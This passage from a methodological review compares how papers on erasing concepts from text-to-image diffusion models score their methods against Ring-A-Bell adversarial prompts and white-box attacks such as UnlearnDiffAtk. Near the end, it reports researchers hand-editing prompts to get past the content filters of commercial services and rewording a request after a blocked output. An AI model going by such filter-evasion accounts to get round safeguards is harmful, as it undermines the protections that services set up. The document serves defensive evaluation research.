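In 2024, Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced RECE, an extension of UCE. Once UCE has edited the key and value matrices, RECE looks for a vector that undoes the edit. If e is the encoding of the concept's name, it finds the vector e′ that minimises

Σ ‖W_new·e′ − W_old·e‖² + λ‖e′‖²

where the sum runs over the edited matrices. Suppose a matrix were a single number, which the edit changed from 2 to 0.5, and "car" encoded to 3. The word used to produce 6 and now produces 1.5. With λ = 0, the solution is e′ = 12, which produces 6 again. With λ = 0.25, the solution is 6, which produces only 3, but removing this smaller vector does less damage to other concepts. RECE removes e′ just as UCE removed the name, then looks for another such vector, and so on for several rounds. The whole edit takes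 3.4 seconds.

Gong and colleagues tested RECE on sexual content with Ring-A-Bell's prepared prompts and two white-box tests, UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, all based on the same I2P prompts. Ring-A-Bell's prompts succeeded 13% of the time on RECE, 33% on UCE and 70% on ESD. The white-box tests each succeeded about 65% of the time on RECE, 80% on UCE and 65% on ESD. RECE therefore looked about five times as robust as ESD when tested with prepared prompts, but about equally robust in the white-box tests.

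### Seven papers that report "Ring-A-Bell" rates

By 2026, researchers were treating the prompts as an established test. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Ring-A-Bell among "popular adversarial attack benchmarks". The paper's method, OCE, edits the key matrices, as UCE does, but rotates them instead of adding a correction. In a small trial, halving the key and value matrices hardly affected pictures of cats, while a slight rotation changed what the pictures showed. Sun and colleagues concluded that a concept depends mainly on the direction of the weights, and that a rotation shared by a whole layer can change this direction without changing the angles between the weights.

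*PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares matched prompts with and without a concept to find the features in the denoiser's internal activity that are specific to that concept. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses this activity as 1,280 features, only 32 of which are active at any one place. The denoiser is then fine-tuned to turn off the concept's features and leave the others unchanged.

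VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues' method, trains the model on pairs of pictures. To remove Van Gogh's style, for example, it pairs each Van Gogh picture with realistic pictures of the same content. The model learns to denoise the Van Gogh picture towards a realistic counterpart, with either the picture's prompt or an empty one.

The table compares these four papers with three discussed earlier. All rates are percentages for models based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The target concept is sexual content, except in the tests by Weng and colleagues, which used everyday objects and animals. Some prompt counts are inferred from the rates.

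| Paper | Prompts | New or reused | Detector and threshold | Rate after UCE | Rate after the paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, 2024 | 142, from I2P | apparently new | NudeNet, 0.45 | 33.1 | 13.4 |
| Weng and colleagues, 2025 | up to 150 for each of ten classes | new | GroundingDINO | 36.9 | no new method |
| Komaei Koma and colleagues, 2026 | 200, from I2P | new | OpenNSFW2 | 32 | no new method |
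| Farashah and colleagues, 2026 | 107 | reused | NudeNet | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | not given with the results | apparently reused | NudeNet, 0.6 | 39 | 5, or 0 with an added step |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | 285, in three sets | apparently reused | NudeNet, 0.6 (stated for I2P) | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Xiang and colleagues, 2026 | 95 | not stated | NudeNet, 0.45 | 29.5 | 4.2 |
| The same, scored differently | 95 | not stated | LlavaGuard with NudeNet | 8.4 | 0.0 |

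UCE's rates for sexual content alone range from 8.4% to 39%, even though it should be the easiest method to compare across papers. It has an exact solution and involves no random training, so two groups that list the same words to remove and keep should end up with the same model. The last two rows show that changing the detector is enough to move the rate from 29.5% to 8.4%.

Results for other removal methods show which differences persist from one paper to the next. The next table gives the success rates, in percent, of Ring-A-Bell prompts for sexual content from the four papers that introduced the methods above. Xiang and colleagues calculated theirs using NudeNet alone. RACE is a fine-tuning method that trains against adversarial input vectors.

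| Model | Gong and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 83.1 | 98 | 94.7 | 96.8 |
| ESD | 69.7 | – | 40.7 | 50.5 |
| UCE | 33.1 | 39 | 16.1 | 29.5 |
| RECE | 13.4 | 18 | 17.9 | 10.5 |
| RACE | – | 21 | 94.4 | – |
| MACE | – | 5 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| STEREO | – | 12 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | – | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

(Jiang and colleagues print an average of 1.4 for STEREO, but the rates for their three sets average 1.8.)

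RACE stopped most of the prompts in one paper and almost none in the other. Both groups started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the prompts worked nearly every time on their unmodified models, so weak prompts can't explain the gap. The two copies of RACE probably differed. Jiang and colleagues' copy did have some effect, since it cut the success rate of MMA-Diffusion's prompts from 96.5% to 43.9%.

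Large differences between methods in one paper mostly appear in the others too. ESD's rate is always well above UCE's, and the rates for MACE and AdvUnlearn are always low. RECE is about 20 points better than UCE in three papers, but in the fourth UCE is ahead by five images out of 285. Readers can therefore use "Ring-A-Bell" figures to compare methods within one paper, at least when the gap is wide, but they shouldn't compare rates from different papers. This also applies to newer models. For the unmodified FLUX.1-dev, Sun and colleagues report a rate of 93%, while Farashah and colleagues report 72%.

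### What a frozen set offers, and how methods come to fit it

A fixed set of prompts gives every method the same test, and anyone can repeat it on a new model with little effort. Sun and colleagues used one to score 14 models, including the unmodified model and variants of the same method.

The risk is that developers train or choose their methods against the kind of prompt that will later score them. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe the usual form of such training as a loop with two steps. The first searches for an input vector v that still evokes the concept. For golf balls, it adds noise n to a picture of a golf ball and minimises

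‖n − ε(z, v)‖²

where z is the noisy picture and ε is the noise that the model under training predicts. The better v describes a golf ball to the model, the better the prediction. The second step changes the model so that v stops working, and the loop starts again.

Measuring v reliably requires many samples of noise, so each search takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, AdvUnlearn draws one new sample at each step of the search, and RACE uses the same sample throughout. Yin and colleagues argue that these shortcuts make v represent the concept less accurately, so the removal misses more of it. They propose keeping the single sample but adding a term that holds the encoding of v close to that of the concept's name.

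Training against attacks is a sensible way to build a robust method, but once a developer has trained on inputs similar to the test prompts, a low score on those prompts is weaker evidence that the method resists other kinds of input. In a small example, Sun and colleagues added RECE's search for leftover vectors to their own method, OCE, and to SPEED, another fast editing method. On SPEED, the success rate fell from 20% to 0% for Ring-A-Bell prompts and from 24% to 1% for MMA-Diffusion prompts, but only from 20% to 10% for ordinary I2P prompts. On OCE, the Ring-A-Bell rate fell from 5% to 0% and the I2P rate from 11% to 5%.

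The added step used vectors calculated from the edited matrices, not the benchmark's prompts, so the models can't have memorised the test. But both the step and the prepared prompts work through the text encoding, and the improvement was most complete there, so the zeros alone make the removal look more thorough than it was.

Developers can also fit a method to a benchmark by using the benchmark to choose settings. Jiang and colleagues tested several versions of PEAK on 285 Ring-A-Bell prompts, the same number as in the main test. Depending on which weights they fine-tuned, 0, 1, 4 or 7 prompts succeeded. They adopted the version with 0, though image quality and other tests also influenced the choice. The strongest methods differ by no more than these versions do, with 2 prompts succeeding against AdvUnlearn and 5 against MACE. So although even 7 successes is a low rate (2.5%), choosing settings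 on the test set could decide which method ranks first.

Like Ring-A-Bell, PEAK also contrasts matched prompts with and without the concept. PEAK compares the denoiser's activity on these prompts to find the features to silence, while Ring-A-Bell compares their text encodings to build its test prompts. Even so, a method that suppresses what distinguishes such pairs should do well against prompts that exaggerate that difference, and perhaps less well against prompts that evoke the concept in other ways.

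### Frozen prompts next to a white-box test

Jiang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same models. UnlearnDiffAtk, the white-box test, started its search from ordinary I2P prompts, apparently 118 of them. The table gives success rates for sexual content, in percent.

| Model | Ring-A-Bell | I2P prompts before the search | After the search by UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.7 | 88.1 | 98.3 |
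| RACE | 94.4 | 62.7 | 96.6 |
| ESD | 40.7 | 17.0 | 83.1 |
| RECE | 17.9 | 13.6 | 58.5 |
| UCE | 16.1 | 25.4 | 86.4 |
| MACE | 1.8 | 8.5 | 73.7 |
| STEREO | 1.8 | 4.2 | 15.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.7 | 6.8 | 17.0 |
| PEAK | 0.0 | 0.9 | 16.1 |

MACE has the widest gap, at 72 points. It was level with STEREO on the frozen prompts, but the white-box test succeeded almost five times as often on MACE as on STEREO. When several methods are close to zero, a frozen set can no longer rank them, but a white-box test may still be able to. Even for PEAK, zero successes in 285 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% for prompts of this kind, and the white-box test succeeded 19 times in 118.

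Some of those successes may not show the removed concept, because Xiang and colleagues noticed that NudeNet often flagged images with nothing explicit in them, including armour and puppets. They wrote a stricter rule that combines NudeNet's score with LlavaGuard's assessment of whether the content is recognisable. On 83 human-labelled images, the rule found 15 of the 19 positives and raised no false alarms. The table gives their success rates in percent under both rules.

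| Model | Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet | Ring-A-Bell, stricter rule | UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet | UnlearnDiffAtk, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.8 | 70.5 | 100.0 | 39.8 |
| ESD | 50.5 | 20.0 | 76.1 | 5.6 |
| UCE | 29.5 | 8.4 | 78.9 | 7.7 |
| MACE | 6.3 | 0.0 | 81.7 | 7.7 |
| STEREO | 8.4 | 1.1 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| VisualErase | 4.2 | 0.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 |

With the stricter rule, most of the white-box test's advantage disappears, and on ESD the frozen prompts do better. The large gaps measured with NudeNet alone, including those of Jiang and colleagues, may therefore be due in large part to false alarms, since a search that tries many images has many chances to trigger one.

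The stricter rule may be less accurate on other images, because Xiang and colleagues set its thresholds on the same 83 images they used to check it. It also counts a strongly blurred image as a successful removal, and VisualErase sometimes produces such images. In the white-box column, VisualErase's rates are based on 118 cases, while the rates for the other removal methods are consistent with 142.

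Tests on other concepts give firmer evidence of a gap between Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk because they used a style classifier and a celebrity detector, so NudeNet's errors could not affect the results. For Van Gogh's style, Ring-A-Bell's prompts succeeded 4% of the time on MACE and 20% on RECE, compared with 56% and 64% for UnlearnDiffAtk. For Taylor Swift's likeness on ESD, Ring-A-Bell's prompts succeeded 12% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk's 98%.

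Developers can also fit a removal method to a white-box test. AdvUnlearn's training loop uses much the same search as UnlearnDiffAtk, which succeeded only 2% of the time after AdvUnlearn had removed Van Gogh's style, but an embedding learned on the modified model brought the style back in 44% of cases. VisualErase withstood all seven tests for this style, including TINA+, which starts from an inverted latent and uses no text. But the group behind VisualErase had also developed TINA+, and VisualErase's training with empty prompts addresses the weakness that TINA+ exploits. When that part of the training was left out, TINA+ succeeded 66% of the time.

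### New prompts for each evaluation

One remedy is to make new prompts after the developers have finished their models. For golf balls, a tester who hasn't worked on the method would write new pairs, choose starting scenes that the old set lacks (a kitchen, a museum) and run the search again with different random numbers. The tester would first check the prompts on the unmodified model, then run them once on every method with the same detector. Publishing the prompts afterwards lets others check the result, but the next evaluation then needs a new set. Using a frozen set alongside the new one still allows comparison with earlier results.

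Hsu and colleagues provide some evidence that new pairs can change a ranking, though they weren't looking for it. They kept the 95 starting prompts for sexual content and changed the set of pairs used to compute the concept vector. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for the three removal settings where the prompts succeeded least often.

| Number of pairs | ESD | Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | Negative prompts |
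|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.3 | 24.2 | 32.6 |
| 30 | 24.2 | 37.9 | 28.4 |
| 50 | 35.8 | 42.1 | 34.7 |

Each set of pairs produced a different winner. Two of the methods won by only one image, which is weak evidence that they are better. The change for Safe Latent Diffusion was larger. It tied with ESD on 10 pairs, but on 30 pairs it let through 36 prompts while ESD let through 23. Forget-Me-Not and the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion did much worse than the leading methods on all three sets. A new set of prompts is therefore most likely to change the ranking of methods whose results are close.

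Changing only the length of the prompts can have a similar effect. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, RECE resisted the 16-token set slightly better than UCE did, but UCE did slightly better on the 38-token and 77-token sets. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, which is a reason not to rank close methods on one set.

Testing with new prompts of the same kind can show that a removal method has been fitted to particular strings. To find out whether the method works better against that kind of string than against others, a tester needs inputs made in another way, such as readable descriptions or inputs found by a search that uses the model's weights. The prompts on which Gong and colleagues tested RECE, for example, were apparently new, yet they succeeded far less often than the white-box tests.

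### Four commercial services in 2023

In September 2023, Hsu and colleagues took some of the prompts they had made to test removal methods and also tried them on four online services: Midjourney, DALL·E 2, Gen-2 and a Stable Diffusion XL service run by Stability AI. On most of the services, filters blocked nearly all of the unedited prompts for sexual content, so Hsu and colleagues edited them by hand. The table gives the average number of tokens they had to change per prompt before a service produced the concept.

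| Service | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 36.75 | 5.25 |
| DALL·E 2 | 44.5 | 35.5 |
| Gen-2 | 33.5 | 4.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.33 | 0 |

The prepared prompts had only 16 tokens, but for sexual content the first three services required more than twice that many changes. Those results depended at least as much on the person editing as on the prepared prompt. The prompts worked more or less as prepared only on the Stable Diffusion XL service. The paper gives no success rates for the services, so readers can't tell how many prompts failed even after editing.

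These trials suggest that prepared prompts are less portable than claimed. A tester can send the same text to any service, but a filter may block it before it reaches the image model. If the tester then edits the prompt, the test is no longer fixed in advance. The trials also provide little evidence about concept removal. According to Hsu and colleagues, the makers of DALL·E 2 had filtered adult content out of its training data, so the model may never have learned some of what the prompts asked for.

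Services still check both requests and outputs. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues asked a GPT-based image service to replace Taylor Swift's face in a picture with an invented one, to make training material for VisualErase. The service blocked the output, and after they reworded the request, it blocked the input.

### What published use can show

Comparing papers shows which tests researchers use and how far their results agree. It can also expose problems that no single paper would, such as the two incompatible results for RACE. But the published figures are seldom enough to tell why a newer method has a lower rate. The method may remove more of the concept, suit this kind of prompt, or have been compared with poor reproductions of other methods.

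Selection makes the trend towards zero harder to interpret. Five papers in the first table introduced a removal method, and in each paper's main results for sexual content, the new method had the lowest or joint-lowest Ring-A-Bell rate. Researchers who got a worse result might have improved the method until it did better, left out the test or not published. A group with no method of its own could make a fairer comparison by obtaining each model from its developers, scoring them all with one detector, and using both the frozen prompts and a new set that no developer had seen.
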